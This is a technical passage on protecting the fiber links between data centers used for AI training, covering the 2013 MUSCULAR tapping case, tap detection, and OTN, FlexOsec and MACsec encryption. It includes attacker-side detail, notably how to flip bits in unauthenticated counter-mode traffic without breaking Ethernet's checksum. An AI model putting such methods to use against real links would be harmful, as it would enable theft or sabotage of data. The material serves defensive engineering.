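The cost then grows with the number of wavelengths, since each needs its own receiver and storage. A fiber with 64 channels of 400 Gb/s carries 3.2 terabytes per second, or about 276 petabytes a day, and traffic in the opposite direction is on another fiber. Shortly after the disclosures of 2013, the industry blog Telecom Ramblings raised a similar objection to spying on raw wavelengths in *Looking For the NSA, the Press Digs Up the Fiber* (2013), arguing that it would be far easier to get sorted and searchable data from the companies themselves.

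An eavesdropper may need only a small part of the traffic, though there is probably too much to record all of it. As the previous section showed, one unencrypted wavelength can be enough if the operator sends a model's weights over it. The 2013 case shows how an intelligence agency dealt with more data than it could keep.

### The Google and Yahoo links

The best-documented case of an agency reading traffic between data centers is MUSCULAR, a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran with its British counterpart, GCHQ. *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013), published in The Washington Post on 30 October 2013, described the program using interviews with officials and documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the documents, the two agencies were copying entire data flows from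 the fiber links between Yahoo's data centers and between Google's.

Google and Yahoo had good physical security at the ends of those links. Google's data centers had guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks, and both companies had reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of fiber for their own use. Insiders told the reporters that the companies had reason to think these private networks were safe, but much of the traffic inside them was unencrypted. A hand-drawn sketch in an NSA presentation showed the boundary between the public internet and Google's internal network, with a note that encryption was "added and removed here!" A user's message could be encrypted up to that boundary and then travel between data centers in readable form.

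This internal traffic was valuable partly because the companies kept copies of users' data in several places. Yahoo sometimes sent entire e-mail archives, with years of messages and attachments, from one site to another, so a tap could capture old messages as well as new ones.

GCHQ first sent everything it collected into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA tools then decoded the companies' internal data formats, and filters selected what the agency wanted and discarded the rest. The agency tried to discard the traffic of Google's web crawler, for example, which indexes public web pages. GCHQ let the NSA contribute 100,000 search terms. According to an internal count dated 9 January 2013, the system had sent 181,280,466 new records to NSA headquarters in the preceding 30 days. The records included text, audio and video, as well as data about who had written to whom.

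Even with this filtering, when Yahoo moved a large number of mailboxes between data centers, the data overwhelmed the NSA's main analysis database and the agency had to limit collection. A five-day buffer for the 64-channel fiber described above would need about 1.4 exabytes (1.4 million terabytes) of storage. An agency that wanted training traffic would have to filter it in the same way and know the format well enough to recognize the useful parts.

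### Where the agencies got access

It is much less clear how the agencies reached the traffic. A guest interviewed by PBS about the story acknowledged that outsiders didn't know where the tap was or exactly how it worked. Apart from the agencies' own description, the evidence for the tap was that they had data in special formats that Google and Yahoo used only on their private networks. Dice's *How NSA Hacked Yahoo, Google Datacenter Networks* reports that the access point was designated DS-200B and that an unnamed telecommunications company provided the access. The access point was outside the United States, where the NSA worked under looser legal restrictions.

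The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, denied the story on the day it appeared. PBS reported him saying that the agency was "not authorized" to do this and had to go through a court. But he had been asked about breaking into databases, and neither he nor the questioner had read the article. Reason pointed out that his reply, that the NSA had no access to the companies' servers, didn't address a story about the circuits between them. A later version of the *Washington Post* article, on the Pulitzer Prizes' website, includes an NSA statement that the agency targets only valid foreign intelligence, and a statement from Google's chief legal officer that the company had not given any government access to its systems.

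BizWest's *N.Y. Times* (2013) summarizes a New York Times article in which people familiar with the companies' infrastructure said they believed spies had gained access through fiber-optic cables owned by carriers such as Verizon and Level 3. According to the Times, Level 3 may have approved the access. When asked, Level 3 replied that it complied with the law in each country where it operated. Techdirt's *Was Level 3 The Weak Link* interprets this reply as a strong hint that the government had obtained access through the carrier and forbidden it to talk. That is plausible, but a company that had not given the government access could have replied the same way.

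If a carrier did cooperate, MUSCULAR was partly a tap and partly access at a carrier. Nobody needed to bend a fiber in secret, because the carrier could have installed a splitter during ordinary maintenance. SURVEILLE (2014), a European research project that assessed surveillance technologies, used a splitter on a fiber backbone to model what was publicly known of the agencies' methods. The legal details would have made little technical difference to Google and Yahoo, because their data left their buildings in readable form and somebody else controlled part of the route.

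### What the companies encrypted

Google had begun to encrypt its links before the story came out. In September 2013, its head of security engineering, Eric Grosse, said the company was racing to do so and called the situation "an arms race". In March 2014, Google announced in *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* that it was encrypting every Gmail message as it moved between data centers, and said the previous summer's revelations had made this a top priority.

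Yahoo had not announced a plan to encrypt traffic between its data centers when the story appeared. It announced one in November 2013 and finished the work on 31 March 2014, according to The Next Web's *Yahoo fully encrypts traffic between data centers* (2014). Microsoft's general counsel made a similar commitment in December 2013, in *Protecting customer data from government snooping* (Smith, 2013). Microsoft had no direct evidence of a breach but didn't want to take chances, so its main services would encrypt customer content between data centers.

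These commitments differ in scope. Yahoo's covered all traffic between its data centers, Google's March announcement concerned e-mail, and Microsoft's concerned customer content. A company's own gradients and model weights are neither e-mail nor customer content, so a promise worded like Google's or Microsoft's wouldn't necessarily cover a training run. An operator that encrypts the whole link doesn't have to decide which traffic is sensitive.

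### Undersea cables

In the 1970s, US Navy divers placed recording devices on a Soviet copper telephone cable in the Sea of Okhotsk. The devices could pick up the cable's signals from outside. A fiber cable gives off no comparable signal, so a tap at sea would have to reach the glass itself, through armor and past a conductor that supplies high voltage to the amplifiers. Getting access is much easier at the station where the cable comes ashore, especially with the carrier's help.

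*Multichannel Hybrid Quantum Cryptography for Submarine Optical Communications* (2025) proposes a cable that would make bends easier to detect. Its fiber can carry light in a few spatial patterns, called modes. In the paper's model, the kind of bend used for tapping moves a measurable amount of light from one mode to another. Existing long-distance cables use single-mode fiber, so an operator would need new cable to use this method.

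### Power alarms and reflectometry

The simplest way to look for a tap is to measure the light that arrives and raise an alarm if it drops. Connectors, flaws and repairs also reduce the light, so operators design links to tolerate some loss. In an example from Karlsson and colleagues, this margin is 3 dB, and an alarm set at that level will probably miss every tap that takes less than half the light. A more sensitive alarm would catch weaker taps but would also go off often when there is no tap. On a long route, the operator needs to measure the light at every amplifier, because an amplifier that holds its output steady can hide a loss earlier in the route.

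False alarms become a serious problem on a large network. At the low end of Meta's figures, the traffic between two regions needs about 313 fiber pairs, or 626 fibers. If each fiber gave one false alarm a year, the operator would have to investigate about 12 a week, some at remote places along the route.

Reflectometry shows where the loss is. An instrument sends light into the fiber and measures the tiny part that imperfections in the glass scatter back. Light from further away takes longer to return, about 10 microseconds per kilometer, so the instrument can plot the returning light against position. A new bend and a new splice both appear as a step in the plot, so a technician has to find out which it is. A monitoring port that was already there when the operator made the first measurement causes no change in later plots.

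A more elaborate method, Brillouin sensing, sends a strong pulse one way through the fiber and a steady beam the other way. The two interact through sound waves in the glass, most strongly at a frequency that depends on the local temperature and strain. A change in that frequency can show where someone has disturbed the fiber, even if little light is missing, but weather and nearby construction can also disturb the fiber.

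### Polarization and fiber fingerprints

Handling a fiber also changes the polarization of the light in it. A coherent receiver already tracks polarization to recover the data, so the operator may not need new equipment on the route to detect the handling.

*Fiber-Optic Communication and Torsion Sensing via a BB84-Inspired Polarization Scheme* (2026) reports that twisting a bend-resistant fiber strongly changed the polarization, while warming it from 24 to 35 °C or stretching it by up to 0.2% had a negligible effect. Some everyday changes might therefore not set off an alarm. But this was a laboratory test without a tap, and an outdoor cable moves in ways that a short fiber on a bench doesn't.

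Polarization drifts naturally on installed cables as wind moves those on poles and traffic shakes those under roads. *Analysis of polarization drift of optical signals over deployed aerial-inground fiber connections* (2026) studies this drift, which is large enough to be a research subject in its own right. Researchers have used machine learning to separate harmful events from harmless ones, but a classifier trained on one cable learns the disturbances of that cable and the characteristics of its receiver. *Variational Autoencoder Domain Adaptation for Cross-System Generalization in ML-Based SOP Monitoring* (2026) addresses the problem of transferring a classifier to another system. Transfer matters because an operator with hundreds of fibers can't easily stage taps on each one to produce training examples.

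Fiber fingerprinting gives much lower error rates, but it checks the identity of the equipment at the far end rather than detecting taps. Every piece of fiber has a random pattern of imperfections, so it scatters light back in its own pattern. *Coherent transceiver architecture enabling data transmission and optical identification* (Civelli, Secondini and colleagues, 2024) describes a coherent transceiver that can pause its data, sweep its laser across a range of frequencies and read the pattern of the last half meter of fiber at the far end. If the pattern matches the stored one, the transceiver is connected to the right equipment.

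In the simulations, the chance of a false alarm or a miss was below one in 10<sup>20</sup>, with a pause of less than a tenth of a millisecond and a distance under 10 km. At 400 Gb/s, such a pause delays at most 5 MB of data. The simulations assumed ideal correction of laser noise and no dispersion, the spreading of light pulses in the fiber. A more important limitation is that the method would detect an impostor who replaced the equipment at the far end, but not someone who bends the fiber halfway along, because that leaves the last half meter unchanged.

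### How much leaks before an alarm

Even a detector that eventually finds every tap needs time to do it. Adhikari and Nötzel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection in Optical Fiber via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering*, calculated how long. They treated detection as a statistical test: the operator sends repeated probes through the fiber and decides whether the returning light fits an undisturbed fiber better than a tapped one. For a weak tap that diverts a fraction *ρ* of the light, the number of probes *k* that the operator needs grows as

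*k* ∝ ln(1/*λ*) / (*ρ*²*E*)

where *λ* is the chance of missing the tap that the operator will accept and *E* is the energy of each probe. It isn't expensive to be more certain: reducing the chance of a miss from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number of probes. Finding a weaker tap is expensive, because halving *ρ* makes the number four times as large. Stronger probes help, and so do better receivers, but this inverse-square rule applies even to the best receiver that quantum mechanics allows.

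Suppose an operator needs 1,000 probes to detect a tap that takes 1% of the light. Each probe takes about half a millisecond to cross 100 km of fiber, so the alarm comes after half a second. The number of probes needed grows with the inverse square of the fraction of light taken, so a 0.1% tap needs 100,000 probes, or 50 seconds. In that time, one 400 Gb/s wavelength carries 2.5 TB, more than the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model. Adhikari and Nötzel count everything the link sends before the alarm as potentially stolen. This is an upper limit, because a very weak tap may not collect enough light to decode, but an eavesdropper who can work with less light has more time before the alarm.

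When an alarm goes off, the operator also has to decide whether to stop the traffic. Stopping it leaves thousands of GPUs idle, possibly over a false alarm caused by a truck passing over the cable, while continuing lets a real eavesdropper collect more data during the investigation. Encryption avoids this choice because it protects the data from the start, whether or not anyone notices the tap. It also protects the data when a carrier gives the eavesdropper access, as may have happened in 2013, which would not set off an alarm. Detection is still useful on an encrypted link because it can warn of sabotage, or of someone recording the traffic and hoping to decrypt it later.

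## Encrypting the optical transport frame

The optical transport network (OTN) standards define the layer 1 frames used on long-distance links, and let carriers send Ethernet, storage traffic and older telephone signals through the same equipment. Encrypting the contents of the OTN frame protects all of this traffic at once, along with the gaps in it.

### Encrypting the OPU payload

The older OTN frame is a grid of bytes with 4 rows and 3,824 columns. The equipment first places the client signal, the traffic to be carried, in a payload area of 3,808 columns, or 15,232 bytes. Two columns in front of the payload describe how the signal is packed, and together with the payload they form the optical payload unit (OPU). The equipment then adds overhead for identifying and monitoring the signal along its whole route, which makes an optical data unit (ODU). The last layer, the optical transport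 unit (OTU), adds overhead and error correction for the next stretch of the route.

The client signal rarely fits the payload area exactly, so the equipment adds filler to keep the area full at all times. In ITU-T's example, a 1.0625 Gb/s storage signal in the smallest container delivers an average of 13,062.6 bytes in the time it takes to send one frame. The sender puts 13,062 bytes in some frames and 13,063 in others, records the number in the overhead and fills the remaining space with stuffing. Ethernet packets arrive irregularly, so the equipment puts idle frames between them, which the far end removes.

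The equipment then encrypts the payload area and leaves the overhead readable. According to *"In-flight" Encryption in Service Provider Networks*, which the chipmaker Microsemi published in 2016, makers put the authentication tag in overhead bytes that the OTN standard had reserved for future use, so the frame stayed the same length. AES with a 256-bit key was common, but makers used it in different modes. Some used GCM, and others used counter mode (CTR), which encrypts in the same way but doesn't produce a tag.

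*Key synchronization for end-to-end ODU service encryption* points out that using reserved bytes can cause trouble between equipment from different makers. One maker may put the tag where another expects something else. The two ends also need a way to agree on keys, and according to *A protocol for Optical Data Unit service encryption* (2015), the main OTN standard had no bytes for that either. That paper's protocol reuses other overhead bytes as a channel between the two ends and has both ends change keys at the same frame. A receiver that changed one frame late would decrypt that frame with the wrong key and lose its contents.

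### Encryption that passes through switches

An OTU ends at the next piece of OTN equipment, but an ODU stays intact along the whole route. A carrier's switch can read the ODU's overhead and move the whole ODU to another fiber without opening the payload. Path encryption, in which the two ends encrypt the payload, therefore requires no keys at the switches between them, even if those switches belong to several carriers.

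Microsemi describes two ways to use this encryption. A customer with its own wavelength can encrypt everything on it as one large container. In Microsemi's example, two data centers send ten 10 Gb/s Ethernet signals this way and later replace them with a single 100 Gb/s signal without changing the encryption. Alternatively, a carrier can encrypt a small container for each customer and combine the containers on one wavelength. The frame around them stays unencrypted, so switches can separate the containers and send them in different directions.

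Sharing a wavelength in this way reveals more to someone who taps the fiber. They can't read the contents but can see how many containers there are, how large each one is and the overhead that identifies it. Some containers can also change size while in use. Microsemi promotes this as a way to add capacity when a customer's workload grows. An observer who saw a container between two data centers grow from 10 to 100 Gb/s could guess that a large job had started.

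### FlexOsec

ITU-T designed Flexible OTN (FlexO) for links faster than 100 Gb/s. It combines 100 Gb/s streams called instances, so an 800 Gb/s link has eight. FlexOsec, its optional encryption and authentication, appeared in an amendment to ITU-T's *Flexible OTN short-reach interfaces* (2020). Lightwave's *ITU enhances G.709 Optical Transport Network standards series* (2021) described it as added security for short links. FlexOsec is now Annex A of ITU-T's *Flexible OTN common elements* (2024), or G.709.1, which covers both short and long links. ITU-T's *Optical transport network security* (2021), or Supplement 76, surveys the uses of encryption in the OTN layers. Nine companies supported the supplement, including Ciena, Cisco and Huawei.

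When the client is an 800 Gb/s Ethernet signal, the sending equipment works as follows:

1. It removes the error correction that protected the signal on the way from the router, and recovers the Ethernet stream as a series of 257-bit blocks.
2. It distributes the blocks in turn among the eight instances, each of which puts them in the payload areas of its own frames.
3. It fills in the frames' overhead.
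4. It encrypts the payload of each instance separately, using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, and writes the authentication tag into the overhead.
5. It interleaves the eight instances, scrambles the result, and adds alignment markers and the error correction for the fiber.

Encrypting each instance separately means no circuit has to encrypt more than about 100 Gb/s, but a large network needs many circuits. The low end of Meta's figures, 16 petabits per second between two regions, would require 160,000 instances in each direction.

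It also creates a risk of reusing an initialization vector, which would be disastrous for GCM. The overhead includes a frame number, which is an obvious choice for the part of the vector that increments with each frame. But the frames of all eight instances are aligned, so eight frames could have the same number at once. If the instances also shared a key, and nothing else in the vector differed, the equipment would encrypt all eight frames with the same keystream. To prevent this, each instance needs its own key or its own identifying number in the vector.

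### What FlexOsec covers

A FlexO frame has 128 rows of 5,140 bits. The first 1,280 bits hold three overhead fields, and almost everything after them is payload. ITU-T's summary sheet *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024) describes how FlexOsec treats each field.

| Field | Main contents | Encrypted | Authenticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment markers | Patterns that show the receiver where a frame starts | No | No |
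| Extended overhead | The tag, frame number and other security fields; fields for regenerators and error correction | No | Partly |
| Basic overhead | Instance and group numbers, fault status, type of payload, a management channel | No | Yes |
| Payload | The client signal, including its gaps | Yes | Yes |

The unencrypted fields make up about 0.2% of the frame. The sender can't encrypt the alignment markers because the receiver has to find them before it can decrypt anything. The markers don't need authentication, since altering them only stops the receiver from finding the frames, and an attacker could do that more easily by cutting the fiber.

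The basic overhead needs protection from changes even though it isn't secret. An attacker who could change the instance numbers, for example, could make the receiver reassemble the eight streams in the wrong order. The extended overhead is harder to protect because a tag can't cover itself, and if it covered a field that a regenerator rewrites along the route, the check at the far end would always fail.

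The security fields also include a key index that identifies which key the receiver should use, a number that identifies the cipher, and a channel for messages about keys. This channel has to be readable without a key because the two ends may need it before they share one. ITU-T doesn't specify the messages and leaves key management to the operator. Equipment from two makers could therefore encrypt the payload identically and still be unable to set up a link.

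### One span at a time

ITU-T describes FlexOsec as protection for a single link or span between two OTN nodes that belong to the same operator. Each node decrypts incoming data and re-encrypts it before sending it on. On a route from data center A to data center B through two OTN switches, X and Y, FlexOsec would need keys for three links, and the data would be readable inside X and Y. Path encryption would need keys only at A and B, and the switches could read only the overhead.

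If a training operator has its own fiber and no OTN switches on the route, the two methods encrypt traffic between the same points. This can remain true with regenerators on the route, because FlexO has a mode in which they read and rewrite only their own overhead and pass on the rest of the frame still encrypted. However, ITU-T also lists regenerators among the nodes that a FlexOsec span can connect, so an operator with regenerators in remote huts should check whether they decrypt frames or pass them through encrypted.

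The difference matters more for an operator that leases capacity from a carrier. If the carrier uses FlexOsec on its own links, someone who taps a fiber by bending it gets only encrypted data, but the carrier still has the unencrypted data in its switches. Span encryption run by the carriers therefore wouldn't have kept the agencies out in 2013 if they got access through Google's and Yahoo's carriers, as some people suspected.

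An operator can also combine the methods. The data centers encrypt their containers from end to end, and the carrier encrypts each link. The carrier then can't read the contents, and someone who taps a fiber can't see the containers' overhead.

### What an observer sees

Suppose two sites exchange gradients for one second out of every five and send almost nothing in between. If they encrypt individual Ethernet frames, an observer may still be able to see each burst, measure the length of a training step and estimate how much data the sites exchange. FlexOsec encrypts the whole payload, including the idle blocks between packets, so those blocks look the same as encrypted gradients.

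At 800 Gb/s, an observer with a suitable receiver would see about 1.2 million FlexO frames every second, both during and between bursts. Each frame would have the same length, the same alignment markers and a payload that looks random. The observer could not tell where each packet began or ended, which machines were communicating or whether the sites were training a model.

The overhead reveals little about the traffic. One field records how much of the payload area the client signal fills. An Ethernet signal runs at a constant rate and includes its own idle blocks, so this number changes only with tiny differences between the clocks at either end, not with how much data is being sent.

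Other information is more useful to an observer, who can count the wavelengths in use, see that each carries Ethernet, and notice when the operator adds a link or when one fails. The observer can also read the management channel in the basic overhead, because FlexOsec authenticates it but doesn't encrypt it. An operator that uses this channel to control its equipment therefore needs to encrypt the control messages separately.

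### The 2024 proposal for Ethernet

FlexOsec is part of the ITU's standards, but the IEEE writes the standards for Ethernet. Since 2024, engineers at the carrier China Mobile have been asking the IEEE's 802 committee to adopt similar protection for Ethernet's physical layer. They first presented the idea to Nendica, an 802 group that discusses possible topics for new standards. *Consideration on a new solution of network link security* (Cheng, Wang and Yang, 2024) deals with several kinds of exposed equipment, including industrial sensors and networks inside vehicles. *Follow-up Discussion of Link security* (Cheng, Wang and Lyu) focuses on links within and between AI data centers.

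The PHYsec design encrypted the stream of bits with AES-256 but left out an authentication tag to save time. A receiver that checks a tag has to wait for the whole frame, whereas a PHYsec receiver could decrypt each 128-bit block as it arrived and pass it on. The design also put the encryption parameters in Ethernet's alignment markers, so that encryption would use none of the bandwidth available to customers.

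Cheng and colleagues gave two reasons to think the link would be safe from tampering without a tag. The physical layer already detects and corrects bit errors, so it is sensitive to changes. It also encodes the frames and the gaps between them as one continuous stream, so an attacker can't tell which bits belong to which part of a frame and would find it difficult to make precise changes.

### Tampering without a tag

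Error correction doesn't stop a deliberate attacker. Suppose someone cuts the fiber and connects the two ends to their own receiver and transmitter. The error-correcting code is public, so they can use it to recover the encrypted bits exactly. They can then flip some bits, calculate new error correction for the altered stream and send it on, so the real receiver finds no errors to correct.

In counter mode, an attacker who flips a bit in the encrypted data flips the same bit in the decrypted data. An Ethernet frame ends with a checksum, which PHYsec also encrypts, but the attacker may still be able to keep the checksum correct without reading the frame.

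A simple checksum shows why they can. Suppose the sender adds one bit to each message to make the number of 1s even. The message 1011 has three 1s, so the sender transmits 10111. With the keystream 00110, this encrypts to 10001. The attacker, who knows neither the message nor the keystream, flips the second and third bits to get 11101. The receiver decrypts this to 11011, which has four 1s, and accepts the message as 1101 instead of 1011. Flipping any other two bits would also have passed the check, so the attacker didn't need to know where the message started.

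Ethernet's 32-bit checksum is much better at catching accidental errors, but it has the same weakness. It too is built from exclusive-ors, and certain patterns of flipped bits leave it valid wherever they fall within a frame. The shortest spans 33 bits, 15 of them flipped, and anyone can work it out from the published formula. High-speed Ethernet also scrambles its data, and descrambling turns each flipped bit into three, at fixed distances from one another. The attacker's pattern therefore becomes three copies of itself. Each copy leaves the checksum valid, so all three together do as well.

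An attacker could therefore change a few neighboring numbers in a large frame without knowing where the frame began. On a training link, those numbers might be gradients. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Training software may detect a number that large, but smaller changes would be harder to detect.

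An attacker who knows when the link is idle can also forge a whole frame. They know what idle blocks look like before encryption, so they can work out which bits to flip to turn them into the frame they want. The receiver would then decrypt a complete message that nobody at the other site sent. The attacker can't see the idle periods, but they might guess them if the training run's traffic follows a regular pattern.

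Cheng and colleagues were right that encryption makes precise changes harder. To alter a particular weight, an attacker has to know where it is in the stream, and encrypting the gaps hides that. Tampering is also riskier than eavesdropping, because the attacker has to interrupt the link to install their equipment. But these obstacles don't protect against someone who only wants to damage the model, or who correctly guesses when the link is idle. With a GCM tag, the receiver would reject all of these changes.

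### The change to AES-GCM

In 2025, the China Mobile engineers turned to links between data centers and added a tag. *Further Discussion of Requirements and Objectives on Ethernet Coherent Link Security* (Cheng and Wang, 2025) describes a site with about 7,000 GPUs connected to three sites with about 1,000 each, over links of 20 to 35 km. On links this long, the delay from checking the tag is small compared with the time the light spends in the fiber, so the main reason for leaving the tag out no longer applies.

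Cheng and Wang (2026) presented a fuller version, *Discussion of Ethernet Link Security for Inter-Datacenter Interconnection*, on 21 January 2026 to the IEEE's 802.1 Security Task Group, which is responsible for MACsec. The proposal covers two types of 800 Gb/s coherent Ethernet link, with ranges of up to 40 km, that another IEEE group was then standardizing. These links use the same frame format as FlexO, so the proposal takes its encryption almost unchanged from FlexOsec. Ethernet's version of the frame has a field called a pad, which the draft standard fills with zeros and receivers ignore. Cheng and Wang would use part of the pad for the tag, the key index and a packet number, so the encryption would take no extra bandwidth. The packet number lets the receiver reject old frames that an attacker resends. Authentication and key agreement would use MACsec's existing protocols.

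Part of their case against MACsec is that it adds 32 bytes to every Ethernet frame. They calculate that this overhead would take a third of the bandwidth for the smallest frames, which are 64 bytes long, and they argue that operators have to plan for this worst case. But their own 2025 slides describe the traffic leaving a data center as mostly large packets, and on a 1,518-byte frame the overhead is about 2%. Their stronger argument is that an operator whose routers don't support MACsec could add encryption by replacing the optical modules, which is much cheaper than replacing the routers.

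### Where the proposal stands

*IEEE 802.1 Working Group January 19-22, 2026 Interim Session* (Rouyer, 2026) recorded the discussion that followed. The minutes don't attribute the comments to individuals or treat them as a consensus, but most were critical. A common objection was that the encryption already worked, which no recorded comment disputed. Equipment of this kind had been on the market since 2017 and had gone through the US government's certification process for cryptography, and customers accepted the delay, equivalent to 1.2 km of fiber. Since operators could use the ITU's standard on the new Ethernet links, there seemed to be little reason to write another.

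Other objections were about keys. One commenter called encrypting the data "the easy part" and said authentication, key agreement and monitoring were harder. In Cheng and Wang's design, the messages for renewing the keys travel over the encrypted link, so if the two ends ever stop using the same key, the receiver can't read the messages that would fix the problem. They propose letting the resulting errors bring down the link and then starting again from the beginning. The critics considered this unacceptable for a critical link. Such an outage would be particularly disruptive in a training run, where thousands of GPUs could be waiting for the data.

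Some participants also worried that the method was too specialized. It depends on the FlexO frame, which many other kinds of Ethernet link don't use, so the IEEE couldn't simply insert it as a new layer in all of them. It also wasn't the Security Task Group's job to tell 802.3, the group in charge of Ethernet's physical layer, how to design that layer. The task group decided to do more work on the subject only if 802.3 asked.

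The task group's later agendas contain no sign that 802.3 has done so. IEEE 802.1's *March 2026 Plenary Session* (2026), *May 2026 Interim Session* (2026) and *July 2026 Plenary Session* (2026) have no item on the proposal. The July agenda does include a new project that Seaman (2026), who chairs the task group, had outlined in May in *MAC Data Security*. Seaman proposed using MACsec's existing security fields over any kind of transport, a different approach from encrypting the physical layer.

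Converge Digest's *OIF's New Projects* (2026) reported in June that OIF had started to write guidelines for another approach, putting MACsec encryption in pluggable optical modules of 1.6 terabits per second. Cheng and Wang had argued that this would be difficult because the module's chip would have to unpack the stream into Ethernet frames and then repack it. If module makers solve that problem, operators could add encryption by changing modules, without a new physical-layer standard, but they would lose the constant stream that hides the size and timing of their traffic.

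## Encryption inside transponders and pluggable modules

The format of the encryption and the chip that performs it are separate choices. A router, a transponder and a pluggable module can all use MACsec, and someone who taps the fiber would see encrypted Ethernet frames whichever one is used. But only the equipment that builds the transport frame, usually the transponder or the module, can encrypt that frame. The format determines what an eavesdropper can observe and whether equipment from two makers can work together. Where the encryption happens determines which connections inside the building carry readable data, what the operator has to replace to add encryption, and whose hardware the operator has to trust.

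### Four places for the encryption circuit

Marvell's *MACsec is moving to the module in scale-across networks* compares three places to encrypt: the router's switch chip, a separate chip on the same circuit board, and the optical DSP inside a pluggable module. A transponder is a fourth option. Marvell makes DSPs with built-in encryption, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the module.

| Where encryption happens | Connections that carry readable data | What an upgrade replaces | Whose equipment handles readable data |
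|---|---|---|---|
| Switch chip | None after the switch chip | The chip, which usually means the router | The router maker's |
| Separate chip on the line card | Circuit board between the two chips | The line card | The router maker's and the encryption chip maker's |
| Transponder | Cable from the router to the transponder | The transponder, or a card in it | The router maker's and the transponder maker's |
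| DSP in a pluggable module | Circuit board and connector between the switch chip and the module | The module | The router maker's, the module maker's and the DSP maker's |

Encrypting in the switch chip exposes the least traffic, because the module receives only encrypted data. A malicious module could disrupt the link but not read the traffic. However, switch chips have very little spare room, and Marvell says that adding MACsec makes them more expensive and that some upgrades require taking the system offline. Using a separate chip avoids changing the switch chip, but the board would probably also need a retimer, which cleans up fast electrical signals. Upgrading the separate chip can also require taking the system offline.

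With a transponder, the weak point is the cable that connects it to the router. This cable normally carries short-range light that varies only in brightness, so an intruder who reached it could tap it with a much simpler receiver than the long-distance fiber requires. In a shared building, the cable may pass through rooms that other tenants can enter.

Encrypting in the module leaves a much shorter connection exposed. In Cheng and colleagues' proposed design for coherent modules, data is unencrypted only between the router and the module at each end. An 800 Gb/s module can receive this data over eight electrical lanes of 100 Gb/s each, inside the router's case. An intruder would have to attach probes to all eight lanes without disturbing the signal, and then send 100 gigabytes a second out of the building.

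The operator also has to manage many more devices if it encrypts in modules rather than transponders. At the low end of Meta's figures, each region would need 20,000 modules at 800 Gb/s, but only 2,500 transponders at 6.4 Tb/s. A module is easier to replace than a transponder, but the operator would have to supply keys and firmware to 40,000 modules across the two regions.

### Encrypting transponders

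Participants in the IEEE's January 2026 discussion pointed out that transponders with built-in encryption are an established product. An operator normally buys the transponders at both ends of a link from the same maker, so the maker can decide for itself where to put the authentication tag and how to exchange keys.

Some of the equipment that Microsemi described in 2016 used counter mode without an authentication tag, so a buyer should check a transponder's key length and whether it uses GCM or another method of authentication.

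FIPS 140-3 is the certification standard for cryptographic equipment in the United States and Canada. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a program run jointly by the two governments issues the certificate. The standard has four security levels. Equipment at the higher levels must show signs of tampering, resist it, or erase its keys when someone opens the case. FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2. *CYBER; Optical Network and Device Security; Security provisions in transport network devices* (2023), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, still lists FIPS 140-2 among its references.

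A certificate covers particular versions of the hardware and firmware, so an operator that installs newer firmware may be running something the laboratory never tested. It also covers only what is inside a defined boundary, so if that boundary is the transponder's case, it doesn't cover the cable from the router. Governments often have separate approval schemes for equipment that carries classified information. A private company that trains a model on its own data doesn't ordinarily need either approval, but certification is still useful because someone other than the maker has checked the equipment.

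### What the ZR specifications leave out

An operator that replaces encrypting transponders with standard ZR modules can lose encryption, because the data paths that OIF specifies for 400ZR and 800ZR have no encryption step. In the 400ZR path, the module corrects errors from the connection to the router, removes the Ethernet alignment markers and descrambles the stream. It then packs the stream into frames and adds a checksum and error correction for the fiber.

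Each 400ZR frame has 2,880 unused bits, enough for 22 authentication tags of 128 bits. Of these bits, 1,920 are in a pad field, which the sender fills with zeros and the receiver ignores. The other 960 are in three of the frame's four 320-bit overhead blocks, which are reserved for future use.

The 800ZR frame is even closer to having encryption, because OIF based it on FlexO. Each 100 Gb/s instance in the frame includes the 480-bit extended overhead field where FlexOsec puts its tag and other security information. But 800ZR doesn't use this field, and senders fill it with zeros.

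A module maker could use the empty fields for its own encryption, but an ordinary ZR module at the other end would ignore the tag, treat the encrypted payload as Ethernet, and output nonsense. The operator would have to buy both modules from the same maker, or from makers that had agreed on a format, and would lose the interoperability that is ZR's main advantage. OIF also designed the ZR formats to keep cost and power low, and encryption circuits add to both.

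The newest specification, 1600ZR, continues this approach. OIF released it in September 2026, and it covers the frame format, error correction, modulation, optical characteristics and how the module packs the Ethernet signal, according to Semiconductor Today. Three months earlier, OIF (2026) said encryption in DSPs was outside the scope of its agreements for 1.6-terabit coherent links.

Routers can still secure a link with ZR modules by encrypting the traffic before it reaches the modules, as Meta's aggregation routers do with MACsec. But OIF says that large cloud companies increasingly use switches with small memories throughout their networks, including on links between sites in the same metropolitan area, where they need encryption. If those switches don't have MACsec, the module is a convenient place to add it.

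### Adding MACsec to the module

In response, OIF launched a MACsec project for 1.6-terabit modules at a meeting in May 2026. The project will produce a white paper that outlines a profile, which is a set of choices among the options that a standard allows. A shared profile would help because two modules that both support MACsec can still fail to work together if they use different options. But a white paper is less binding than an OIF implementation agreement, and makers could still depart from the profile.

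Adding MACsec changes the module more than encrypting the transport frame does. A 400ZR module handles the Ethernet signal as a constant stream, including the gaps between frames, and OIF specifies that it must not add or remove idle characters. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to every Ethernet frame, and making room for them requires removing idle characters. The encryption therefore has to happen before the ZR data path begins. The module would find each Ethernet frame, encrypt it and add the MACsec fields, then pass the longer frames to the ZR circuits as an ordinary Ethernet stream.

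With this order, the light on the fiber still follows the ZR specification, and the encrypted frames still follow the MACsec standard. In principle, a module with MACsec at one site could communicate with an ordinary ZR module at the other, as long as the router behind the ordinary module decrypted the frames. An operator could then add encrypting modules only where its routers can't encrypt.

The disadvantage is that the frames grow after they have left the router. A full-size Ethernet frame takes up 1,538 bytes on the line, including the gap before the next one, and 1,570 with MACsec. If a router sent full-size frames continuously at 800 Gb/s, MACsec would add more than 16 Gb/s, and the module would accumulate about 2 gigabytes of excess data every second, far more than it could store. Either the operator has to limit the router to about 98% of the line rate, or the module has to signal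 the router to pause.

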